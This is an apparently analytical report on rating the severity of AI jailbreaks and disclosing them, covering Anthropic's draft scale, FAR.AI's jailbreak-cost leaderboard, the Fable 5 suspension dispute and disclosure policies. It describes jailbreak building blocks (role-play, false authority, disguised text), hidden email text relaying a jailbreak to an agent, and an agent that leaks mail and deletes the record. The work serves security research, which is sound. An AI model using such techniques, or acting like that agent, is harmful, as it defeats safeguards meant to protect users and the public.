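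Assessors would have to interpret the second reason narrowly. Even if Vassilev is right that developers can never stop every jailbreak, they can often block a particular one. According to Resilient Cyber, after the report that led to the June suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

Anthropic does not explain why judgement can only raise a level. One good reason would be that a developer has an incentive to find excuses to underrate flaws in its own product. Another is that underrating a dangerous jailbreak usually does more harm than overrating a minor one, which mainly wastes engineers' time. But the rule only partly prevents underrating, because a developer can still argue for lower scores on the axes, and a zero for capability gain is enough to dismiss the finding.

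### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines three versions of a case in which somebody jailbreaks a model and makes it find the Log4Shell vulnerability. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find it. The jailbreak is severe because it gives the attacker a way into servers around the world that nobody else has. In the third version, a jailbreak of a present-day model gets the same result. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

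CVSS, which rates the vulnerability itself, still gives Log4Shell a base score of 10, the maximum, and an attacker who finds an unpatched server can still take it over. But CJS rates what the jailbreak adds, and today the attacker could use a free scanner instead of the jailbreak.

The 2021 versions also show why Anthropic lets assessors raise a level. If the technique had found only Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, which could have kept the total fairly low. An assessor could then have raised the level because the vulnerability was new, hard to find and present in so much software.

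The baseline can change quickly. Exploit code for Log4Shell was circulating within days of the flaw's publication, so the capability gain would have been much smaller even a week later. A rating such as CJS-3 could be out of date by the time an analyst opens the report, so it should come with a date and a list of the tools in the comparison.

Log4Shell is an easy case because the baseline goes from no tool to every scanner. Finding B is more typical because other models can do some of the same work.

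### Rating finding B

Suppose the group tests finding B on a leading model, using ten practice programs that the group has deliberately made vulnerable. With the jailbreak, the model writes a working exploit for eight of them. A weaker model with few safeguards does so for six. Two professional security testers estimate that each of the two extra exploits would have taken them about an hour to write. The weaker model writes ransomware and phishing emails just as well as the leading one.

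| Axis | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Two more exploits than the weaker model, saving an expert about two hours; no advantage for ransomware or phishing | Low, or zero if the two extra exploits were luck |
| **Breadth** | Works for several kinds of exploit, for ransomware and for phishing emails that deliver malware | High, or medium if only the exploits count |
| **Ease of weaponization** | The same wording works with each new request, but only about one attempt in five succeeds | Medium |
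| **Discoverability** | The group has told nobody, but one tester developed the technique in an afternoon from posts on a public forum | Fairly high |

The judgement about capability gain is the weakest. A difference between eight and six out of ten could easily be chance, and if there is no real difference, finding B is Informational. The group should test more programs before it sends the report. Results of 80 and 60 out of 100 would be good evidence of a gain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals, about 71 to 87 per cent and 50 to 69 per cent, do not overlap.

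A fair comparison also requires giving both models the same files, tools and number of attempts. If the leading model has to search a whole program for the weakness, the group should not show the weaker model the faulty lines, because finding them may be most of the work.

The breadth rating depends on how assessors interpret the draft. The axis's name, "breadth of capability gain", suggests counting only the exploits, since the ransomware and phishing emails give attackers nothing new. But Anthropic defines it by the number of offensive tasks on which the technique works, which would include all three. The group should list the tasks separately so that an analyst can apply either interpretation.

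Ease is rated medium because, at the success rate in the group's earlier test, an attacker would need about five attempts on average. That is slower than succeeding on the first or second try, but still quick for exploit code, which the attacker can check by running it.

The jailbreak took a single afternoon of work, which suggests a high score for discoverability. The group's silence suggests a score of zero, but it is a weaker guide because anyone who reads the same forum could repeat the work.

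To turn the judgements in the table into a level, the group would have to use Anthropic's scoring tables, which assign points on each axis and convert the sum into one. The group's report should include the reasons as well as the total, as with a CVSS score.

The group should also rate finding B separately for each company's model. Unlike 0DIN's score, CJS has no axis for the number of models a jailbreak affects, and the capability gain depends on what each model can do. The same wording could rate CJS-0 on a small model that writes poor exploits and much higher on a leading model.

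Finally, the group should consider whether anything justifies a higher level. An output that revealed an unknown critical flaw in a popular web server could be enough by itself. Combining finding B with finding A might also qualify, because if hidden text in an email could carry the jailbreak to an assistant that can run programs, an outsider might use finding B without an account.

### FAR.AI's price for breaking a model

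Terms such as "easy to find" and "many retries" are vague. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure the effort in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in mid-July 2026 and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each.

The researchers began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and ways of disguising text. Most were adapted from published research, public code and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives,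 and hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

About 6 per cent of random combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, and about 2 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For expert combinations, the shares were 77 and 46 per cent. The experts did best in the same subjects as the random combinations, so they were mostly exploiting the same weak points more effectively.

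FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), exaggerates in describing the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as extracting harmful information in every subject tested. In the technical report, a jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds in just one subject, and the random jailbreaks tended to work in only one. Even the experts found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on Grok 4.5.

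After no successes in 1,000 attempts, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0 to about 0.4 per cent. If the sample was representative, up to about 400,000 of the 100 million combinations could be universal jailbreaks for Fable 5.

The researchers also left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's answers. Franco's automated search, which does something similar, got harmful answers from Fable 5 in about one attempt in twenty. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because a model can occasionally give harmful answers even if no single jailbreak works on three quarters of requests.

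The costs are most useful for judging discoverability, because they estimate how hard a technique is to find. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are not market prices. Calculating them differently changes the dollar amounts but not the order of the models. The 75 per cent threshold is relevant to ease of weaponization, because a jailbreak that passes it will usually work without many retries.

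None of these figures measures capability gain. A jailbreak that costs $58 might produce an exploit that nobody else could write, or something a free tool does better.

The group could record its own effort in the same way. If it spent $20 on each of 50 techniques before finding that B worked, then finding B cost about $1,000, counting the failed techniques. B would not appear in FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, since it succeeds in only about one attempt in five. It could still be serious on the CJS scale if its exploits were good enough.

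### Choosing the baseline

The developer knows its own model best, but it benefits from a high baseline, which makes jailbreaks of its model look less serious, while the researcher benefits from a low one. Each could choose a comparison that favors their side. For instance, a developer could point to a weaker model that found the same vulnerability once in 50 attempts, and a researcher could point to one that gave up after a single attempt.

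A baseline of what attackers can already get also depends on how well other companies protect their models. FAR.AI put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for hacking on Grok 4.5 at $24. Its *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can use one of these models instead, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds only what Fable 5 can do better than they can.

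This is a sensible way for one company to set its priorities. If it has ten open jailbreaks, it should first repair those that give attackers something new, because repairing one that only gives them what a free tool already does would protect hardly anyone.

But it can also make the situation look better than it is. Suppose only one model can write a certain kind of exploit in January, and a jailbreak that unlocks it is rated High. By June, five poorly protected models can write the same exploit, and the rating has fallen to Informational even though many more people can now carry out the attack. Someone who tracked only the ratings might conclude that safeguards had improved.

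Finding B raises another difficulty because it works on several companies' models. Suppose two of those models are equally good at writing exploits. Each company could say that the capability gain is zero because attackers can use the other company's model. If neither company fixes the jailbreak, attackers keep a capability they would lose if both did. The assessor can avoid this circular argument by excluding from the baseline anything attackers can get only by using finding B on another model.

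The Log4Shell example leaves open how to treat competitors' jailbroken models. Anyone is allowed to use a vulnerability scanner, and no company is trying to stop people from using one to find Log4Shell. A competitor's model, however, may be able to write an exploit only because its safeguards have failed, and the competitor could soon fix them.

A second standard that does not depend on competitors' weaknesses would help. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, for example, requires a model to withstand common types of jailbreak for which other developers already have working defences. Another possible reference point is the capability thresholds described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Every member of the Forum, an industry association, has published a framework in which such thresholds trigger further scrutiny or safeguards.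 A developer could report whether a jailbreak unlocks abilities above a threshold, as well as whether it adds to what attackers already have. The Forum acknowledges that thresholds for advanced hacking are hard to set.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to the first three axes of CJS. The headline does not mention discoverability, another CJS axis, but this is only weak evidence that the Forum dropped it.

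The Forum's proposal may be the successor to the July draft, because the two groups of companies overlap. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all worked on CJS, and a Frontier Model Forum report lists all four as members, along with Meta and OpenAI. Being a member doesn't show that a company supports the proposal or will use it to handle reports. The group should ask each company which scale it uses, and name the scale and its version beside any rating.

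A shared scale would make it harder for one developer to adjust the rules to suit its own model, but developers would still control the scale. Resilient Cyber compares this to software companies running the scoring system for their own vulnerabilities, and expects people to doubt the scale's credibility. It suggests that OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI should run the scale instead, because they have wider membership and established ways of making decisions. It accepts that developers are a reasonable place to start. They have the most experience of jailbreaks, and no outside body could measure capability gain well without access to their models.

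### What the model is connected to

CJS has no axis for the tools and data a model can reach. Resilient Cyber considers this a serious gap. It contrasts a chatbot that answers customers' questions with a model that can change a company's live systems without human approval. The same jailbreak could produce an embarrassing answer from the chatbot but shut down the company's services through the other model.

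In CJS's defence, it rates a technique against a model, and no single rating could be right for the thousands of companies that may connect that model to different systems. The developer could publish a single CJS level that each customer would then adjust, like a CVSS base score, but Resilient Cyber expects that most customers would not adjust it.

A second scale could fill part of the gap. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action an AI agent took during a test, from L0 to L6. At L0, the agent does only what its user asked or refuses the attacker's instruction. In the example for L6, which resembles finding A, an agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of the message. This gets the top grade because deleting the record makes the leak worse.

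A program assigns the grade by applying fixed rules to a log of the agent's actions. The rules consider, among other things, whether an action needed special privileges, went beyond the agent's proper scope or was irreversible. A panel of AI judges, also tested in the paper, mostly ranked the cases in the same order but tended to overlook chains of actions that became worse step by step. In one test, a defence appeared to stop every attack when each attempt counted only as a success or a failure, but the severity scale showed that it had still let through an action outside the agent's proper scope.

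This scale would be useful if the group tested finding B on an agent that can run programs. CJS would measure what the jailbreak gives attackers in general, and the action scale would measure what the agent did with the access it had. The action scale is less useful for a chatbot. If the chatbot writes an excellent exploit and the attacker copies it to another computer, the chatbot has taken no harmful action.

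An agent's grade on the action scale also depends on the test environment. An agent in a practice mailbox with nothing important to steal or delete may get a mild grade, even if it could do serious damage in a real office. The group should describe the permissions the agent had in the test and those customers normally give it.

### From hacking to biology

Anthropic's draft applies only to hacking, but many of the most worrying jailbreaks concern biological weapons. The axes for effort should transfer to that subject fairly easily. FAR.AI used the same method for all five of its subjects, and its results show why a rating for one subject should not be reused for another. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but for each of the other four subjects they found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

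Capability gain is harder to measure in biology. The group can run an exploit on a practice program and learn within minutes whether it works, but nobody can responsibly test instructions for a biological weapon by following them, so assessors have to judge the text. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, for example, scores answers about anthrax by looking for expected technical content. But an answer that includes all of that content may still have an error that makes it useless, or may only repeat a textbook.

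A biology scale would also have to account for a different attacker. CJS gives its highest scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts. That makes sense for hacking, since novices can already download many powerful tools. In biology, the greater danger may come from people with little training who couldn't get started without help. A jailbreak that helped many such people but not experts might score low on an axis designed for hacking.

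The measure of breadth would also need to change. A hacking technique is more dangerous if it works on many programs, but one complete route to one dangerous pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. A jailbreak that covered ten pathogens would not be ten times worse than one that covered a single pathogen, and covering every stage of the work on one pathogen could matter much more than covering more pathogens. This fits Anthropic's point about attacks with several steps.

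The moving baseline is the hardest part to transfer. The scanners that made Log4Shell easy for attackers to find also helped defenders find it, and a patch was available. If several weaker models started giving useful help with a dangerous pathogen, a jailbreak of a stronger model would add less, but defenders would have no comparable patch. A biology scale could instead use a fixed baseline, such as what a person with a stated level of training could do with textbooks and a search engine. The rating would then not fall just because another company's model started giving the same help.

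## When finder and developer disagree about severity

The group and a developer might agree on all the test results for finding B and still rate its severity differently. In June 2026 a disagreement of this kind took Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. US officials treated the finding as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor.

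### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners received it. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with safety classifiers to block hacking tasks.

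Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

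At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

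Anthropic's engineers went to Washington to negotiate, but by 16 June the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attributed the reversal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June named three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. None of these commitments establishes how severe Amazon's finding was.

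### How each side rated the finding

Lutnick's order cited a broad fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order did not explain how the jailbreak related to this fear. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

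Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that unnamed officials later said the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. They also complained about Anthropic's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the suspension would never have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the company had received no details in the first call.

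Anthropic called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak" that had revealed a few simple, minor and previously known vulnerabilities. Over the next two weeks it gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. It tested at least eight models on the exploit, and all of them produced the same demonstration as Fable 5, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

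Anthropic also separates universal jailbreaks from two less serious kinds. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests that are probably harmless but are blocked as a safety margin. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as minor.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at that work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, according to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*. They wrote that models like Fable 5 are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues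 had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about this finding.

The Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That finding is awkward for the department, which had ordered the suspension. But it comes from Anthropic's account, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, which could be strong and still have one serious gap.

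Moussouris was too pessimistic about a fix, since Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time. But she was right about the downside, because the classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she added that other US developers would now feel pressure to block too much.

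### Baseline, breadth and authority

Much of the dispute was about the baseline. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. Officials were therefore worried about everything the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic was rating only the capability that the jailbreak had been shown to add, which was none if eight other models could do the same. Anthropic's draft scale would rate a finding with no capability gain as Informational.

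Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. Moussouris says the researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. If these were easy enough for weaker models to find, finding them would not show whether the technique also unlocks the abilities that only Mythos 5 has. A better test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and the weaker models cannot. Anthropic states that the technique unlocked no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the only comparison it describes uses Amazon's examples. Officials published no evidence that the technique unlocked the model's full abilities.

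The two sides also disagreed about whether the technique was universal, which it would be if it unlocked every hacking ability but not if it only reached the safety margin. Separately, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the head of red-teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute said on 9 June that its staff had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Three weeks later, however, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found one.

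Even with agreement on both points, it would have been unclear who was entitled to decide. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about exports of sensitive technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, and others doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models remotely and nobody ships them abroad. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The order also gave other developers no rule to follow, because it was directed at a single company, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

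The officials had a reasonable point in principle, because if a jailbreak endangers people who never chose to use the product, its developer should not be the only judge of the danger. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. An emergency power to pause a model could fit both positions if officials had to show the developer their evidence within a few days.

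### What each party gains from a high or low rating

Programmes such as 0DIN often pay finders more for more severe findings. If the group were selling finding B, it would have a reason to emphasize the two extra exploits and say little about the six that a weaker model also wrote. But a finder may also accept a rating that is too low. A tester who wants to be invited back to a company's private programme has a reason not to argue, and only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports.

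A developer wants a low rating for flaws in a product it is selling. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, so it had a lot to lose from a severe rating. This incentive doesn't make its rating wrong, but it makes it important that outsiders can repeat the comparison. They can use most of the same models, but they also need the tasks in Amazon's report.

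A developer that stresses how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards should expect officials to take a gap in those safeguards seriously. Anthropic had warned that the hacking skills of its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggested such warnings had not helped Anthropic's relationship with the government.

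Competitors may benefit when the government withdraws a rival's model. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials about Fable 5, but it did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were rivals, customers or both. Amazon is a poor example of sabotage because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, offers Claude through its cloud service, and told Anthropic about the finding. The government may even have asked for Amazon's opinion, according to a Politico source cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). A rival that exaggerates a flaw also risks having officials apply the same standard to its own models.

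Officials had about a day between Jassy's call to Bessent and the order, which was too little time to commission careful tests. They also risked more by doing nothing than by overreacting, because people would have blamed them if an attack had followed, while an overreaction would mostly hurt Anthropic and its users.

They also had reasons to distrust the company. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the two were in court over the consequences. Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the decision. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before the release. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the jailbreak. Evidence of such use would have justified more urgency, but none became public, and Anthropic said the White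 House never raised the issue.

Murphy warned that the episode might make developers less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government. If a report of a minor jailbreak can lead to a product being taken off the market, developers have a reason to look less hard for jailbreaks or to keep quiet about those they find.

### Criteria, appeals and outside tests

Published criteria would have narrowed the argument. When Amazon reported its finding, companies and officials had no agreed scale for jailbreaks, and Anthropic published its draft only after the suspension. Under a scale like that draft, officials would have had to name something that Fable 5 could do with the jailbreak and GPT-5.5 could not. But criteria do not help if one side withholds its evidence. They also have to stay the same while people are using them, and in the OLMo bounty the panel changed its rules after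 the first day.

The rule in Anthropic's draft that a rating can only be raised would have made no difference in June, because the two sides disagreed about whether there was any capability gain to rate. The suspension also weakens the argument that overrating a jailbreak mainly wastes engineers' time. In this case, overrating may have deprived customers of a model for 19 days and left them with a classifier that blocks more of their ordinary work. If new tests contradict the evidence behind a score, the assessor should rescore the finding from scratch.

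Appeals are common in ordinary software security. In the CVE programme, an organization such as the Apache Software Foundation first decides whether a report about its own software deserves a CVE number. If the finder disagrees, the case can go to MITRE, the non-profit that manages the catalogue. Bugcrowd has an appeals process and HackerOne offers mediation. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel is on HackerOne, so the group could ask whether mediation is available for a report made there. But the companies are the platforms' customers, so a finder may doubt that a mediator is neutral. Anthropic had no such process when the government imposed its own rating on Fable 5, so short of going to court, it had to negotiate with the department that had issued the order.

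**Outside retesting** partly happened, with mixed results. Moussouris was well qualified, having created bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon and served on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic had chosen her, and she reviewed the report without describing any tests of her own. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat" and suggested that her involvement may have made matters worse. CAISI was more acceptable to the government as a tester. Its tests came before the controls were lifted, but nobody has said how much they influenced the decision.

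A retest is more convincing if both sides choose the tester and agree on the method before they know the result. Suppose the developer gives finding B a zero for capability gain and the group gives it a one. They could agree on an outside tester, 100 new practice programs of varying difficulty, a weaker model for comparison and the number of attempts. They could also agree that the gain counts as real if the two models' confidence intervals do not overlap. If the jailbroken model then exploits 80 programs and the weaker model 60, the developer accepts a score of at least one. If the results are 70 and 66, the group accepts the zero. This takes time and money, so it is worth doing only when the answer would change how the developer responds.

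### The adjudication panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a more permanent solution, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which adds an independent panel that can overrule a developer that rejects a report. They argue that a developer should not have sole authority to recognize a flaw, especially if nobody else can verify it. In ordinary disclosure, a finder whose report the developer rejects can do little except go public. Going public works less well for a disputed claim about bias or harm, because readers can't tell whether the finder's examples are typical.

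The process depends on an expanded model card, in which the developer has to describe the system's intent (what it is for and how well it should work) and its scope, including known problems the developer does not expect to fix within a year. The panel then judges a report against the card instead of a universal definition of a flaw.

The table shows how finding C moves through the process. In this example, the developer promises in the assistant's card that the assistant corrects dangerous medical misconceptions, and the developer disputes the group's figures.

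| Step | What happens in general | What happens to finding C |
|---|---|---|
| **Submission** | The finder sends sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not produce, and argues that they violate the card. | The group sends its 200 conversations and quotes the promise about misconceptions. |
| **Triage** | The developer checks that the samples support the report. If not, it rejects the report on technical grounds. | The assistant did accept false beliefs in 75 of the conversations, so the report passes. |
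| **Review** | The developer decides whether the behaviour is within the scope and violates the intent. It can also request more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. | The developer objects that the group chose unusually plausible false beliefs, and rejects the report. |
| **Appeal** | The finder can take any rejection to the panel. | The group appeals. |
| **Evidence** | The panel can ask the developer for data to support the rejection. The two decide whether the data are too sensitive to show the finder. | The developer shows the panel a random sample of real conversations, in which the assistant accepted 12 per cent of false medical beliefs. The group does not see them, because they contain patients' details. |
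| **Decision** | The panel either upholds the rejection or recognizes the flaw, and the developer then has to start work on it. | The panel decides whether 12 per cent breaks the promise. |

Allowing developers to give evidence privately is the most useful part of this design. They can defend their position without exposing users' conversations or trade secrets, so they cannot use confidentiality as an excuse for not having a good answer. Cattell and colleagues expect finders and developers to settle most cases directly, which would keep the panel's workload light.

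If the card does not mention medicine, the developer could reject finding C as outside the assistant's purpose. Cattell and colleagues propose a separate procedure for common uses that the card leaves out. The panel first checks whether enough people use the assistant for medical questions, for example by comparing their share with a threshold set in advance. If so, it assesses how severe and widespread the harm is and asks the developer about technical obstacles. It can then recommend treating the problem as a flaw, adding the use to the card or taking temporary measures. It can also decide that the public should know about the problem even though it is out of scope.

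The independent panel remains largely untested. Cattell and colleagues planned to try it at the OLMo bounty, with independent experts mediating between participants and the developer. But according to McGregor and colleagues, staff from OLMo's developer and its partner in safety assessment judged the reports. Volunteers took the participants' side and helped them improve rejected reports, which moved some towards acceptance, but the developer's side still made the decisions. The judges also found that harm sometimes depended on the user's intent or on local law and custom, and they had to consult legal and other specialists. A permanent panel would need such experts for every subject people discuss with a chatbot.

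The card also gives the developer a great deal of control. The developer could list agreement with false medical beliefs as a known problem that it doesn't plan to fix, which would put finding C out of scope. The procedure for common uses partly guards against this, but someone has to set its threshold, and Cattell and colleagues don't specify one.

The process is also better suited to deciding whether a flaw exists than how severe it is. Anthropic's classifiers were supposed to block the request that Amazon's researchers got through, if only as a precaution, so a panel might easily have agreed that this was a flaw. To decide whether the flaw was minor, the panel would then have needed a severity scale and a test on harder vulnerabilities, and 90 minutes would not have been enough time for that.

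## Whom else to tell and when to publish

After reporting a finding to a company, the group has to decide whom else to tell and when to publish. Both decisions depend largely on how severe the flaw is and how easily it can be fixed.

A period of secrecy is most useful when publication would help attackers and the company can fix the flaw in the meantime, as with finding A, the email assistant that forwards private mail. Neither condition clearly holds for finding C, the agreement with false medical beliefs, so secrecy would mostly stop users from protecting themselves. The hardest case is a dangerous flaw that nobody can fix, because waiting doesn't make the details any safer to publish.

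When a flaw is severe, private notice matters more, because early publication would do more harm. A long delay is also more dangerous, because attackers may find the flaw themselves before users hear of it.

### Transluce's 60-day limit

Transluce tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer, though the two can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Behavioural flaws have no set period, so Transluce decides case by case, partly based on whether a specific fix exists or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem.

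The policy has exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, or give them only to the developer. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. Transluce may also remove personal information and withhold some test prompts.

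Under another exception, Transluce may publish without warning a developer that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This protects researchers from a company that might answer a private report with a legal threat, but the company's users lose the chance of a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. An intermediary can sometimes avoid this problem. According to Longpre and colleagues, CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports about any AI system, so Transluce could warn a hostile company through CERT/CC without identifying itself.

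The broadest exception covers binding agreements. An evaluator may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to test a model before its release, and in such cases Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy.

### Deadlines for other people's software

Anthropic and OpenAI also have policies for publishing flaws they find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains the 30- and 45-day limits that take effect in January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed limit.

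| Situation | Transluce, for AI systems | Anthropic, for other people's software | OpenAI, for other people's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary case** | Generally 60 days at most | 30 days if High or Critical, otherwise 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner | Usually only with the maker's consent |
| **The maker is working on a fix** | Longer by agreement | 14 more days on request | No deadline to extend |
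| **Attackers already use the flaw** | No separate rule | 7 days, and possibly 7 more | May publish without consent |
| **The maker does not reply** | No separate rule | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days and publishes at the deadline | May publish without consent |

Under Anthropic's policy, a dispute about severity can change the publication date. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who lowers a flaw from High to Medium gets 15 more days. If there is credible evidence of attacks, the limit is 7 days regardless of the rating.

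OpenAI's approach leaves more time for difficult repairs, but a maker who keeps promising progress could delay publication for a long time. A fixed limit gives the maker a date to plan for, and the finder doesn't have to threaten anybody. The group should therefore choose a publication date before it sends its report and state the date in the report.

Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give customers time to install it. Finding A needs little or no delay if the email assistant runs on the company's own servers, because every user gets the fix at once.

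### What other evaluators hold back

Transluce designed its policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent AI evaluations. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. As Transluce describes it, the requirement does not specify a number of days, so the 60-day limit appears to be Transluce's own choice.

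SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, sets no number of days in its published practices. It shows its reports to developers before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove results merely for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds hazardous biological details and states whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Such a statement is useful in any redacted report, because readers can't judge for themselves how much the missing details matter.

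MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, faces a similar problem when it compares models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives each of eight open-weight models an overall grade and a measure of how much jailbreaks weaken it. It pools all eight models when it reports results by type of harm or category of attack. MLCommons withholds the attack prompts and the code that generates them, but authorized auditors can examine them under controlled conditions.

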